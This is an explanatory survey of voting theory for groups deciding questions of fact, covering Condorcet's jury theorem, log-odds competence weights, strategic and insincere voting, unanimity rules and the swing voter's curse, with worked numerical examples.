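# Strategic and misaligned experts in collective decisions

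## What does a group take for granted when it weighs votes by competence?

A group that has to settle a question of fact can take a vote, give some members more votes than others, or follow whoever knows most. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied since the eighteenth century how often each method gives the right answer, and their best-known theorems support relying on large majorities and giving more competent members more votes. These theorems assume that votes honestly reflect what members know. But an expert, human or AI, may have reason to misreport what it knows, and research on strategic and misaligned experts examines what the group then loses and how it can protect itself.

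### Two states, private signals and a vote

The standard model has two possible states of the world and two possible decisions. For example, a defendant is guilty or innocent, and the jury convicts or acquits. The group wants its decision to match the state, which nobody sees directly. Before any evidence arrives, each state has a prior probability, which many of the theorems set at one half. Each member then receives a signal, a private and imperfect piece of evidence that points to one state or the other. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007), the signal represents a member's whole opinion, whatever mix of facts, experience and expertise lies behind it. A member's competence, p, is the probability that her own judgement is correct.

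A weighted majority gives each member a weight, and the side with more than half of the total weight wins. Two special cases are simple majority, where all members have equal weight, and the expert rule, where the most competent member has all the weight.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if all members judge independently and have the same competence, above one half, the probability that a simple majority is right rises towards one as the group grows. If their shared competence is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) reports that at a competence of 0.6, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three members and 71.0% with seven. At a competence of 0.8, the figures are 89.6% and 96.7%.

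*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves where the gain from adding voters comes from. When two members join an odd-sized group, they can change the result only if the original group decided by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its decision. They correct a wrong decision when both are right and overturn a right one when both are wrong. The ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, where p is each member's competence. At a competence of 0.6, the newcomers correct three decisions for every two they spoil.

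Much of the criticism of the theorem concerns its assumption that votes are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Jurors who all watch that footage will mostly make the same mistake, and adding jurors will not help. A secret ballot will not help either, because a shared cause can correlate votes that never influenced one another. This problem comes from the evidence, however, so even honest jurors would have it.

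### Why the best weights are log-odds

Equal votes waste information when some members are better judges than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman independently found the rule that is right most often when members judge independently and the two states are equally likely beforehand. It is a weighted majority in which each member's weight is proportional to

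log( p / (1 − p) ),

the logarithm of the odds that she is right.

Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's competence follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the odds of guilt are 1. A signal of guilt from a member of competence p multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p), and a signal of innocence divides them by the same number. A member of competence 0.9 therefore changes the odds by a factor of 9, and a member of competence 0.6 by a factor of 1.5. When signals are independent, these factors multiply and their logarithms add, so guilt is more likely than innocence exactly when the log-odds on the side of guilt have the larger sum. The weighted majority therefore picks the more probable state for every possible set of signals, and no other rule can have a higher probability of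 being correct.

A member's weight depends only on her own competence, although her influence on the result also depends on the size of the group and who else is in it. Unequal priors don't change the weights, only the total that a decision needs. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A member who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, which amounts to reversing her vote. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers this troublesome in real elections and uses weights of at least one.

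The formula also determines when the group should follow one person. With competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow her vote. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes simple majority, because any two members together now outweigh the remaining one.

### Five members, three rules

Shapley and Grofman's main illustration is a group of five, with two experts of competence 0.9 and three weaker members of competence 0.6. In natural logarithms, each expert has a weight of 2.20 and each weaker member 0.41. (Shapley and Grofman print 0.954 and 0.176 because they use base 10, which doesn't change the rule.) The three weaker members together have 1.22, less than a single expert. So when the experts agree, they decide, and when they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other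 three breaks the tie. Weights of 1/3 for each expert and 1/9 for each of the others give the same decisions.

The table shows how often each rule is right in each situation.

| The two experts are | Probability | One expert decides | Simple majority | Best weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both right | 0.81 | 1 | 0.936 | 1 |
| split | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| both wrong | 0.01 | 0 | 0.216 | 0 |
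| Overall | 1 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.927 |

The decimals for simple majority come from the three weaker members. If both experts are right, the group needs at least one more correct vote, which has probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If the experts split, it needs at least two of the three, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. If both experts are wrong, it needs all three, and 0.6³ = 0.216. The totals are then:

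- One expert: 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.900
- Simple majority: 0.81 × 0.936 + 0.18 × 0.648 + 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.877
- Weighted majority: 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927

Simple majority does worse than a single expert because the three weaker members sometimes outvote two experts who are both right. The weighted rule prevents this, but still uses the weaker members' votes when the experts disagree and always following the same expert would be no better than chance.

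### From signals to votes

The argument from Bayes' rule is about how to weigh signals, so it applies to votes only if every vote reveals the voter's signal. The usual notation makes this premise easy to miss. Shapley and Grofman define p as the probability that a person makes the better choice, so a single number covers both what she knows and how she uses that knowledge.

The theorem still holds if p is the accuracy of a member's votes, whatever her reasons for casting them, as long as the votes stay independent. But p is then no longer a fixed trait that a group can measure once and turn into a weight, because a member who votes to influence the result may vote differently when the group changes the weights. The new weights would then rest on accuracy measured under the old ones.

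Game theorists distinguish three ways of voting. Informative voting means voting as one's signal indicates. Sincere voting means voting for the option one would choose if one decided alone on one's own signal. The two coincide when both options are equally likely beforehand and both errors are equally bad, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.2 and a juror of competence 0.6 receives a signal of guilt. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt is then only 27%, so an informative vote is "guilty" while a sincere vote, if both errors are equally bad, is "innocent". Strategic voting means voting for whatever gives the result one wants, given how others vote.

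A strategic voter cares about the cases in which her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. Under simple majority in the group of five, her vote is pivotal when the other four split two against two. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each member, in which no member gains by changing only her own. Honest reports can therefore last among strategic members only if they form an equilibrium, so that no member does better by voting some other way when everyone else votes informatively.

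### Four reasons to report something else

The least sinister reason for insincere voting is the counting rule itself. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone need not be an equilibrium even when all members want the same thing. Insincere voting can help the group. If two of the three weaker members in the group of five agreed always to cast opposite votes, their votes would cancel out, and simple majority would be right 91.8% of the time instead of 87.7%. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that, under the best weights, members who share a goal have no reason to vote against their signals, because informative votes already produce the better decision for every possible set of signals.

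The proof assumes that members share a goal. A member whose interests differ may prefer a decision that the group, with the same information, would reject. For example, a juror who is slightly more afraid than her colleagues of convicting an innocent person may vote to acquit on evidence that would persuade them to convict. Nitzan and Paroush restrict their result to people with "identical objectives", but their first example is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who could easily want different things from a budget. Shapley and Grofman make a similar restriction in a footnote, excluding cases in which members' preferences differ so much that they cannot agree on the criteria of choice.

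Rewards for rank or reputation work differently, because the member may not care what the group decides. A forecaster who wins a contract only if she ranks first cares how her report compares with other people's, and a junior doctor may care how hers sounds to a senior one. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention related but less calculated motives, such as a reluctance to express unpopular views.

The extreme case is a hostile member, who wants the group to decide wrongly. Shapley and Grofman come close to this in an example with three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong while the other two are each right with probability r. Nobody knows which voter is which. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the group does better than simple majority if it follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes. When r is 0.9, it is right 82% of the time instead of 81%. No set of weights can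 reproduce that rule. Shapley and Grofman suggest that such a situation might arise if a malicious opponent deceives or bribes one voter, but add that the story does not really matter because their interest is in the mathematics.

### Competence without alignment

A member is competent if her judgement is usually correct, and aligned if she wants what the group wants. Neither quality implies the other, and the log-odds formula uses only competence. It gives two experts who are each right nine times in ten the same weight of 2.20, even if one of them would gain from a wrong decision.

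A group that estimates its members' competence from their past answers takes for granted that their incentives will stay the same. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study groups that make such estimates, so that a member who was right on k of m past questions gets an estimate of k/m. This record of past reports is a good guide to an expert's future reports if her incentives stay the same, but a poor one if she had nothing at stake in the old questions and has a great deal at stake in the next. Shapley and Grofman mention another shortcut, judging members by how often they agree with the majority. By that standard, a bloc large enough to form the majority would look highly competent whatever it wanted.

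Weighting also changes how much each member's motives matter. If everyone in the group of five votes informatively, each expert is pivotal 30% of the time under simple majority and 38% under the best weights, while each weaker member drops from 22% to 9%. Giving the experts more influence makes the group more accurate, but also more exposed to any expert who is misaligned, most of all to one who is hostile.

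Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to worry less about strategic voting in general. Many people care about voting truthfully for its own sake, and when a vote is very unlikely to be pivotal, even a mild concern for truthfulness outweighs the expected gain from voting strategically. This argument is persuasive for a national electorate, but much less so for a committee of five in which an expert's vote settles more than a third of the decisions.

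## Why would voters who share a goal vote against their own information?

Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that voters whose preferences depend on a state of the world they cannot see can have good reason to vote against their own judgement, even if they disagree only about the facts. This can happen among jurors who all want the right verdict. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) contrasts this case with one in which voters know which of two options they prefer. Those voters normally have no reason to vote tactically, since voting for the other option can only hurt them.

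Austen-Smith and Banks studied groups whose members have identical preferences, are equally competent, and each receive an independent private signal about which of two states is true. The signals may be more reliable in one state than in the other. Sincere voting by everyone is in general not an equilibrium in this model, so they concluded that the jury theorem still lacked a satisfactory foundation in rational choice.

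A voter's choice matters only when her vote is pivotal, so she loses nothing by assuming that it is. Under simple majority, her vote is pivotal only if the others are tied, and a tie may be more likely in one state than in the other. Assuming a tie therefore gives her evidence about what the other members saw, and this evidence can outweigh her own signal.

### Three voters and a tie

Suppose three voters choose between A and B by simple majority. A and B are equally likely to be correct, and both errors are equally bad. Each voter sees signal a with probability 0.9 if A is correct and 0.4 if B is correct, and otherwise sees signal b. A medical test that rarely misses a disease but gives many false alarms behaves like this.

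A voter who decided alone would follow whichever signal they received. After signal a, the probability of state A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. After signal b, the probability of state B is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6), or 86%.

Now suppose she holds an a and the other two vote informatively. Her vote matters only if they split, in which case the group's three signals are a, a and b. The probability of that evidence is

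- in state A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- in state B: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

State B is now more probable, at 54%, so she should vote B even though two of the three signals point to A. Her own a signal multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The other two signals, an a and a b, together favor B, because a b is much stronger evidence for B than an a is for A. They multiply the odds of A by (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375, which is enough to outweigh her own signal. If her own signal is b, the case for B is stronger still, so her best strategy is to vote B whatever she sees.

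| How the three vote | Right in state A | Right in state B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All informatively, two votes needed for A | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| One always votes B, two informatively | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Two or three always vote B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| All informatively, three votes needed for A | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% |

When all three voters follow their own signals, simple majority chooses A too readily, and one voter who always votes B partly corrects this. But if a second voter reasons the same way, the group chooses B whatever its evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann stress that this strategic reasoning cannot be universalised, because each voter who uses it assumes that the others are sincere. One fixed vote for B and two informative votes form an equilibrium, but the three voters would have to settle who ignores her signal. Three fixed votes for B are also an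 equilibrium, because no single voter can change the outcome.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the reasoning with nine jurors. One juror believes the defendant is guilty and imagines that her eight colleagues are split four to four. She infers from the four who believe in innocence that innocence is likelier than she thought. But the tie is evidence only if jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence, or the reverse. If they recognise both equally well, the four colleagues who believe in guilt exactly cancel the four who believe in innocence.

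Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, prove, however, that under simple majority any difference in signal reliability between the two states stops sincere voting from being an equilibrium once the group is large enough. A tie among the other voters consists of many pairs of opposite votes, and each pair shifts the odds in the same direction, while a voter's own signal counts only once. Suppose signals are right 61% of the time in state A and 60% in state B. Each pair then multiplies the odds of A by only 0.991, but in a group of 99 a tie contains 49 pairs, which is enough that a voter with signal a should vote B.

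### The rule has to fit the evidence

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to require all three votes for A. A voter is then pivotal only when both of the others have voted A. If her own signal is a, the evidence is three a's, which strongly favours state A. If it is b, the evidence is a, a and b, which favours B. Either way she should vote as her signal indicates, because the rule already makes the correction she would otherwise make herself.

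To state the condition in general, suppose that A needs at least k of n votes. Let q_A be the probability of signal a in state A, and q_B the probability of signal b in state B. If the group holds j signals of a and n − j of b, the odds in favour of choosing A are

R(j) = γ × (q_A / (1 − q_B))^j × ((1 − q_A) / q_B)^(n − j).

Here γ stands for the prior odds of state A, multiplied by the cost of wrongly choosing B and divided by the cost of wrongly choosing A. A is the better choice when R(j) is above 1. Informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when

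R(k) ≥ 1 ≥ R(k − 1).

A pivotal voter whose signal is a knows that the group holds k a signals, so she is willing to vote A only if R(k) is at least 1. If her signal is b, the group holds k − 1 a signals, and she is willing to vote B only if R(k − 1) is at most 1. In the example, γ is 1, R(2) is 0.84 and R(3) is 11.4, so the rule should require three votes for A.

The same two inequalities determine the best quota. Because R rises with every additional a signal, a rule that meets them chooses the better option for every possible number of a signals. Austen-Smith and Banks proved this equivalence. Among equally competent members with identical preferences, informative voting is an equilibrium if and only if the voting rule is the best way to aggregate the signals.

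The equivalence can fail even if members differ only in how they weigh the two errors. In an example from Laslier and Weibull, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and signals are right 80% of the time when the defendant is innocent and 70% when she is guilty. Two of the three jurors consider both errors equally bad, while the third thinks acquitting a guilty person is 2.05 times as bad as convicting an innocent one. Simple majority is still the best rule for the three as a group. But when the other two split, the third juror would rather convict even if her own signal points to innocence, as would any juror who considers a wrongful acquittal more than 2.03 times as bad as a wrongful conviction.

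A group can also keep its quota and change when a vote matters. If it picks one vote at random and follows it, a voter's choice matters only when hers is picked, and being picked gives her no evidence about anyone else's signal. Sincere voting is then best whatever the others do, but the group ignores all the other votes. Laslier and Weibull show that adding a little of this randomness to majority rule makes sincere voting the only equilibrium, and the probability of error still falls to zero as the group grows.

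Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, use costly recounts instead. A vote can then matter by turning a narrow win into an outright one, which saves everyone the cost of a recount. With suitable recount thresholds, this motive dominates in a large election and leads informed voters to follow their signals. The thresholds need precise calibration, however, so the result shows that sincere voting is possible more than it offers a practical proposal. Meirowitz and Acharya (2015), in a different paper with the same title, keep the voting rule but add voters who receive no evidence either way. They find that the informed voters in a large electorate then vote sincerely, provided that the different types do not all vote for the same option.

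### Members of unequal competence

When members differ in competence, the two directions of the equivalence need to be considered separately. Informative voting is still an equilibrium under the best weights and threshold. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) give a short proof in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* Suppose a member could improve the decision by sometimes voting against her signal. The group could then change the rule so that it applied her strategy to her honest votes. The new rule would be better than the best one, which is impossible.

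Informative voting can be an equilibrium even when the group has not chosen the most accurate rule. In the group of five with two experts and three weaker members, simple majority is less accurate than voting with the best weights, yet informative voting is an equilibrium under both rules. Two weaker members could make simple majority more accurate by always casting opposite votes, but if only one of them fixed her vote, accuracy would fall from 87.7% to 85.5%.

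If everyone must have an equal vote, perhaps to keep the ballot secret, even the best quota may leave some members with a reason to vote against their own information. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of two in which one member is always right and the other is not. Suppose the rule chooses A when they disagree. The weaker member should then always vote B, so that the expert's vote decides the outcome. If the expert votes A, the votes differ and the group chooses A, and if the expert votes B, the vote for B is unanimous. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also prove that, under equal votes, checking the least competent members is enough to establish whether informative voting is an equilibrium. Their signals are the weakest, so the evidence from being pivotal outweighs them most easily.

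All these problems arise only if there is some asymmetry between the two states. Suppose the states are equally likely, the errors are equally bad, each member is equally competent in both states, and the rule treats the options alike. Then a member is as likely to be pivotal in one state as in the other, so she can ignore the other voters when deciding how to vote, even if the votes are poorly weighted.

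Log-odds weights are risky because they reduce each member's competence to one number. The voters in the three-voter example are right 75% of the time on average. A group that knew only this figure would give them equal weights and use simple majority, which gives them a reason to vote against their signals. The group would have to know their accuracy in each state to discover that A should need three votes.

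### Strong priors and public experts

A strong prior can make sincere voters ignore their signals. For example, a juror whose signal is correct 60% of the time, and who starts with a 20% probability of guilt, votes "innocent" even after a signal of guilt. In a jury of five such members under simple majority, considering the case where their vote is decisive does not change this. Their signals are equally accurate whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so a two-to-two split among the other four gives no evidence either way.

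If conviction requires all five votes, a juror is pivotal only when the other four have voted "guilty". If they vote informatively, the probability of guilt is 65% when her own signal also points to guilt and 46% when it points to innocence. Strategic reasoning here leads her to follow her signal, which she would ignore if she decided alone. The jury is then right 80.7% of the time, slightly more than the 80% it would achieve by always acquitting, whereas informative voting under simple majority would achieve only 68.3%.

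An expert's public advice affects the odds in the same way as a prior. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, study committees in which everyone hears an expert who is more accurate than any single member but can still be wrong. They show that it is never an equilibrium for all members to vote on their private signals alone. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and each member 60%. A member's vote matters only when the others tie, and if the others follow their own signals, a tie favors neither option. The expert's advice then gives odds of 4 to 1 for one option, and a disagreeing member's signal gives only 1.5 to 1 for the other, so she does better to vote with the expert.

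If nearly everyone follows the expert, no single vote can change the outcome, so no member gains by voting on her own signal instead. The group is then right 80% of the time, whatever its size, while a group of 25 that ignored the expert would be right 84.6% of the time. There are better equilibria, in which some members follow the expert and others follow their own signals, but members would have to coordinate to reach them. Kawamura and Vlaseros found that majorities in their laboratory mostly followed the expert, and they suggest letting only some members hear the advice.

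### Do real voters think about ties?

Few voters probably ask themselves what a tie would imply. In large groups, it may not matter whether they do, because Laslier and Weibull proved that if members have even a slight preference for voting sincerely, sincere voting is an equilibrium in every sufficiently large committee. Their theorem supports Dietrich and Spiekermann's point about voters who value truthfulness.

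In small committees, by contrast, a voter has a real incentive to vote correctly when the others split, which happens a third of the time in the three-voter example. She may not need subtle reasoning to do so. If all three vote informatively, the group is wrong in 35% of the cases where the state is B but only 3% where it is A, and a member who noticed this might well start leaning towards B. Laboratory evidence is another reason not to dismiss the theory. Kawamura and Vlaseros report that the first experiment on strategic jury voting found behaviour largely consistent with it.

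Cursed equilibrium, a concept Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, allows for voters who reason in this way only partly. A cursed player correctly predicts how often the others take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. The player gives weight χ, a number between 0 and 1, to the belief that the others behave in their average way regardless of what they know, and weight 1 − χ to the truth. The concept reduces to ordinary equilibrium when χ = 0, and the player is fully cursed when χ = 1.

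In the three-voter example, the other two voters tie with probability 0.18 in state A and 0.48 in state B. For a voter whose signal is a, the average probability of a tie is 0.27. If she is fully cursed, she uses 0.27 for both states, learns nothing from the tie and votes A. If she is partly cursed, her estimate for each state lies between the true probability and 0.27, and sincere voting is an equilibrium once χ exceeds about 0.18. In larger groups a tie is stronger evidence, so χ must be higher for voters to ignore it, but voters with χ above about 0.72 vote sincerely in a group of any size.

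## Do strategic voters still reach the right decision?

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proved that when voters share a goal, strategic voting always has an equilibrium at least as accurate as sincere voting. Some combination of the voters' strategies makes the right decision most likely. No voter can gain by changing her strategy alone from that combination, because they all want the right decision and no other combination makes it more likely. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium. It is at least as accurate as sincere voting, which is one of the available combinations. So if sincere voting makes a large group almost certain to be right, some equilibrium does too.

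If all members are alike, they do not need to take different roles, because the best strategy for them all to share is also an equilibrium. If one member could gain by changing strategy, the group would gain if everyone changed slightly in the same direction, so the shared strategy would not be the best. In the earlier example, three voters see signal a with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.4 in state B. Their best shared strategy is to vote B after signal b and to vote A with probability 0.977 after signal a. The group is then right 81.05% of the time, compared with 81.0% if everyone votes informatively.

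McLennan's theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but the members may still end up in a bad one, such as one in which three members always vote for B.

### When members agree only in part

The proof no longer works if one member can gain at another's expense, but large elections can still reach the right decision when voters disagree a good deal. In *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) study two-candidate elections in which voters have different preferences and noisy private evidence about a state of the world that affects them all. They show that a large electorate almost certainly elects the candidate who would have won if all the private evidence had been public, a property known as full information equivalence.

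The result requires the state to lie on a single scale and to move everyone's preferences in the same direction. For example, voters may disagree about how dangerous an epidemic must be to justify restrictions, but more danger must not make any of them less willing to accept them. Voters also need to know how preferences are distributed in the electorate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that full information equivalence generally fails when voters lack this knowledge. A close vote could then mean that preferences are unusual rather than that the evidence is mixed.

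As the electorate grows, the share of voters whose vote depends on their private evidence falls to zero. The number of such voters can still be large, though, and they can decide the election because a candidate who needs x percent of the vote gets very close to x percent.

An example in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* shows how strategic votes can help. An epidemic is either high-risk or low-risk, and a restrictive policy needs 60% of the vote. Twenty percent of voters always support it, 30% always oppose it, and 50% support it only if the risk is high. Each voter receives a "high" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If the voters whose support depends on the risk always follow their signals, the policy's expected share when the risk is high is exactly 60%, so its chance of passing is close to one half however large the electorate. If they also vote for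 it after a quarter of "low" signals, its expected share is 62.5% when the risk is high and 55% when it is low, and a large electorate almost certainly decides correctly in both cases.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* considers groups of voters who can change their votes together. Its main theorem is that, in a large electorate, every approximate equilibrium that withstands such coalitions leads to the informed majority decision, which is the option that would win if everyone knew the state. This rules out equilibria in which everyone votes B whatever the evidence, because the voters could abandon them together. But the theorem assumes that voters can organise such a move.

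Few voters could work out how many "low" signals to ignore. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a non-binding poll before the vote. Voters whose preference depends on the state report their signals in the poll, see the totals and then vote for the option they now prefer. Suppose 90% of signals are "high" when the risk is high and 60% when it is low. If about 60% of these voters report a "high" signal, the risk is probably low, even though most signals were "high". Han and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an approximate equilibrium in large electorates and withstands deviations by coalitions. In their simulated elections with signals biased towards one option, AI voters running on a reasoning model reached the informed majority decision more often with two rounds than with one.

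### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that strategic voting undermines the protection a unanimity rule seems to give innocent defendants. The rule seems protective because a single doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

The survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror's signal is right 80% of the time, and each juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 70%. A juror whose signal points to innocence is pivotal only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote according to their signals, the jury then has two signals of guilt and one of innocence, which makes the probability of guilt 80%. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own signal.

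If all jurors reasoned this way and always voted to convict, their votes would contain no evidence, and a juror with an innocent signal would want to acquit after all. In a larger jury the equilibrium usually lies in between, with jurors voting to convict after some innocent signals but not others. Let p be the accuracy of signals, t the probability of guilt above which jurors want to convict, and s the probability that a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict. A juror who always votes to convict after a guilty signal then votes to convict with probability

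- g = p + (1 − p)s if the defendant is guilty
- i = (1 − p) + ps if the defendant is innocent.

A juror with an innocent signal is willing to vote either way only if the evidence leaves her exactly at her threshold:

(g / i)^(n − 1) × (1 − p) / p = t / (1 − t).

The first factor is the evidence from the other n − 1 votes to convict, and the second is her own signal. A larger jury has more such votes, so each must be weaker evidence of guilt. The ratio g/i therefore approaches 1, so jurors vote to convict after nearly every innocent signal.

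Feddersen and Pesendorfer's own example has 12 jurors, signals that are right 80% of the time and a threshold of 0.9. Solving the equilibrium for different rules gives these error rates:

| Votes needed to convict | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 12, if all jurors voted informatively | below 0.001% | 93.1% |

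Under unanimity, jurors vote to convict after 58% of innocent signals, and both errors are more common than under simple majority. Only the rule that requires a single vote to convict never convicts an innocent defendant, and it never convicts a guilty one either. Under that rule, a juror is pivotal only if nobody else votes to convict. If the others always vote to acquit, her guilty signal makes guilt only 80% likely, which is below her threshold, so she votes to acquit too.

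A larger jury does not solve the problem. As the number of jurors grows, the probability that a unanimous jury convicts an innocent defendant approaches

[ (1 − t)(1 − p) / (tp) ]^( p / (2p − 1) ).

In the example this limit is 0.84%, while a jury of four convicts only 0.36% of innocent defendants. With signals that are right 70% of the time and a threshold of one half, the limit is 23%.

None of this contradicts McLennan. By the jurors' own weighting of the two errors, strategic voting still improves on informative voting under unanimity, because it convicts many more guilty defendants. The problem is the unanimity rule. In another equilibrium, nine jurors always vote to convict and three follow their signals. This acquits 49% of guilty defendants instead of 65.5% and convicts 0.8% of innocent ones, so the twelve jurors do better when they decide as a jury of three would.

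Real juries often need unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury leads to a new trial. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) models this rule. A juror is then pivotal both when all the others vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer strong evidence of guilt. Coughlan finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity leads to the fewest errors. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* objects that repeated trials waste evidence. If repeated trials need m signals on average to reach a verdict, a single jury of m members deciding by simple majority would be less likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty.

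The limit result also depends on how strong a single juror's evidence can be. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, explain that under unanimity, acquittal depends on the few jurors with the strongest evidence of innocence. A large jury can reliably acquit the innocent only if such evidence can be arbitrarily strong, as a nearly perfect alibi might be. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, no juror's signal is more than 80% accurate.

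Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They gave each person in groups of three or six a signal that was right 70% of the time, and the groups decided by majority or unanimity, in some sessions after a straw poll. Under unanimity without a poll, the theory predicts that people with an innocent signal will vote to "convict" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The participants did so 36% and 48% of the time, so they often voted against their signals, and more often in the larger groups.

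The verdicts fitted the theory less well. Wrongful convictions should have risen from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, but they fell from 19% to 3%. Random mistakes may explain much of this, because under unanimity a single mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* describes behaviour in McKelvey and Palfrey's jury experiments as optimal play plus random error. The strategic incentive looks real, but the experiment gives little support to the prediction that larger unanimous juries convict more innocent people.

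### Leaving the choice to better informed members

So far every member has had to vote. If members can abstain, the less informed ones may help the group by doing so. Suppose two people share a goal, one knows the right answer and the other has no idea, and a coin toss settles ties. If the uninformed person abstains, the group is always right. If she votes, she guesses wrong half the time and creates a tie, so the group is right only 75% of the time.

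Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996. In their model, some voters always support one candidate, while independents want the candidate who suits the state of the world, which only some of them know. An uninformed independent who has no preference between the candidates is strictly better off abstaining, even though voting takes no effort or money, because her vote is most likely to change the result when informed voters are on the other side. If one candidate has more committed supporters, some uninformed independents vote for the other candidate to cancel that advantage and the rest abstain, which lets the informed voters decide the election.

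Abstention can partly replace unequal weights. In the earlier group of two experts and three weaker members, having two weaker members abstain affects simple majority in the same way as having them always cast opposite votes. Accuracy again rises to 91.8%, close to what the best weights achieve. The two have to coordinate, because accuracy falls if only one abstains.

It might seem that in a large electorate, where thousands of people know more, everyone but the best informed should abstain. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, shows that this is wrong. Voters in this model share a goal and differ in competence, and each knows her own competence but not anyone else's. Let r be the ratio of right votes to wrong votes. In a close election, the right option is then about r times as likely to be one vote ahead as one vote behind. An extra vote for the wrong option is therefore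 more likely to matter than an extra vote for the right one, and it turns out that a voter of competence c should vote only if

c / (1 − c) ≥ √r.

This threshold approaches a fixed value as the electorate grows, because r does. If competence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, people with competence above about 0.71 should vote. They make up 59% of the electorate and include some people below the average of 0.75. McMurray proves that equilibrium turnout is also best for the group. Compulsory voting would add many weak signals and count them as much as strong ones, while letting only the top experts vote would discard the combined evidence of moderately informed people.

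*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2010) tested abstention in groups of seven voters, each with a 25% chance of learning the state. Each group also had zero, two or four computerised partisans that always voted for the same option. Without partisans, most uninformed participants abstained. With partisans, they often voted for the other option, even when the partisans' option was more likely beforehand to be correct, and they did so more often with four partisans than with two. McMurray notes, however, that participants in an experiment by Esponda and Vespa failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. Still, a voter doesn't need to think about ties, because the best behaviour for each voter is also the best for the group. She can ask which kinds of voter ought to take part, and act accordingly.

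### When one side wants the opposite

Abstaining in favour of better informed people makes sense only if they would use their information as the abstainer would wish. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) adds independents with opposite goals to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1996 model. The two possible states are numbered 0 and 1, as are the two candidates. "Matchers" want the candidate whose number matches the state, while a slightly smaller group of "nonmatchers" want the other one. An uninformed matcher may still gain by abstaining, because most informed independents share her goal. An uninformed nonmatcher who is undecided between the candidates prefers to vote, because informed independents mostly vote against her interests.

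The wrong candidate can then win. In one of Kim and Fey's examples, 30% of the electorate always support candidate 0, 1% always support candidate 1, 35% are matchers and 34% are nonmatchers. Each voter has a 10% chance of learning the state. If the state is 1, the nonmatchers and the committed supporters of candidate 0, who are 64% of the electorate, would all prefer candidate 0. Yet in one equilibrium, candidate 1 wins with 50.07% of the votes, because the uninformed nonmatchers all vote for candidate 1 and 95% of the uninformed matchers abstain.

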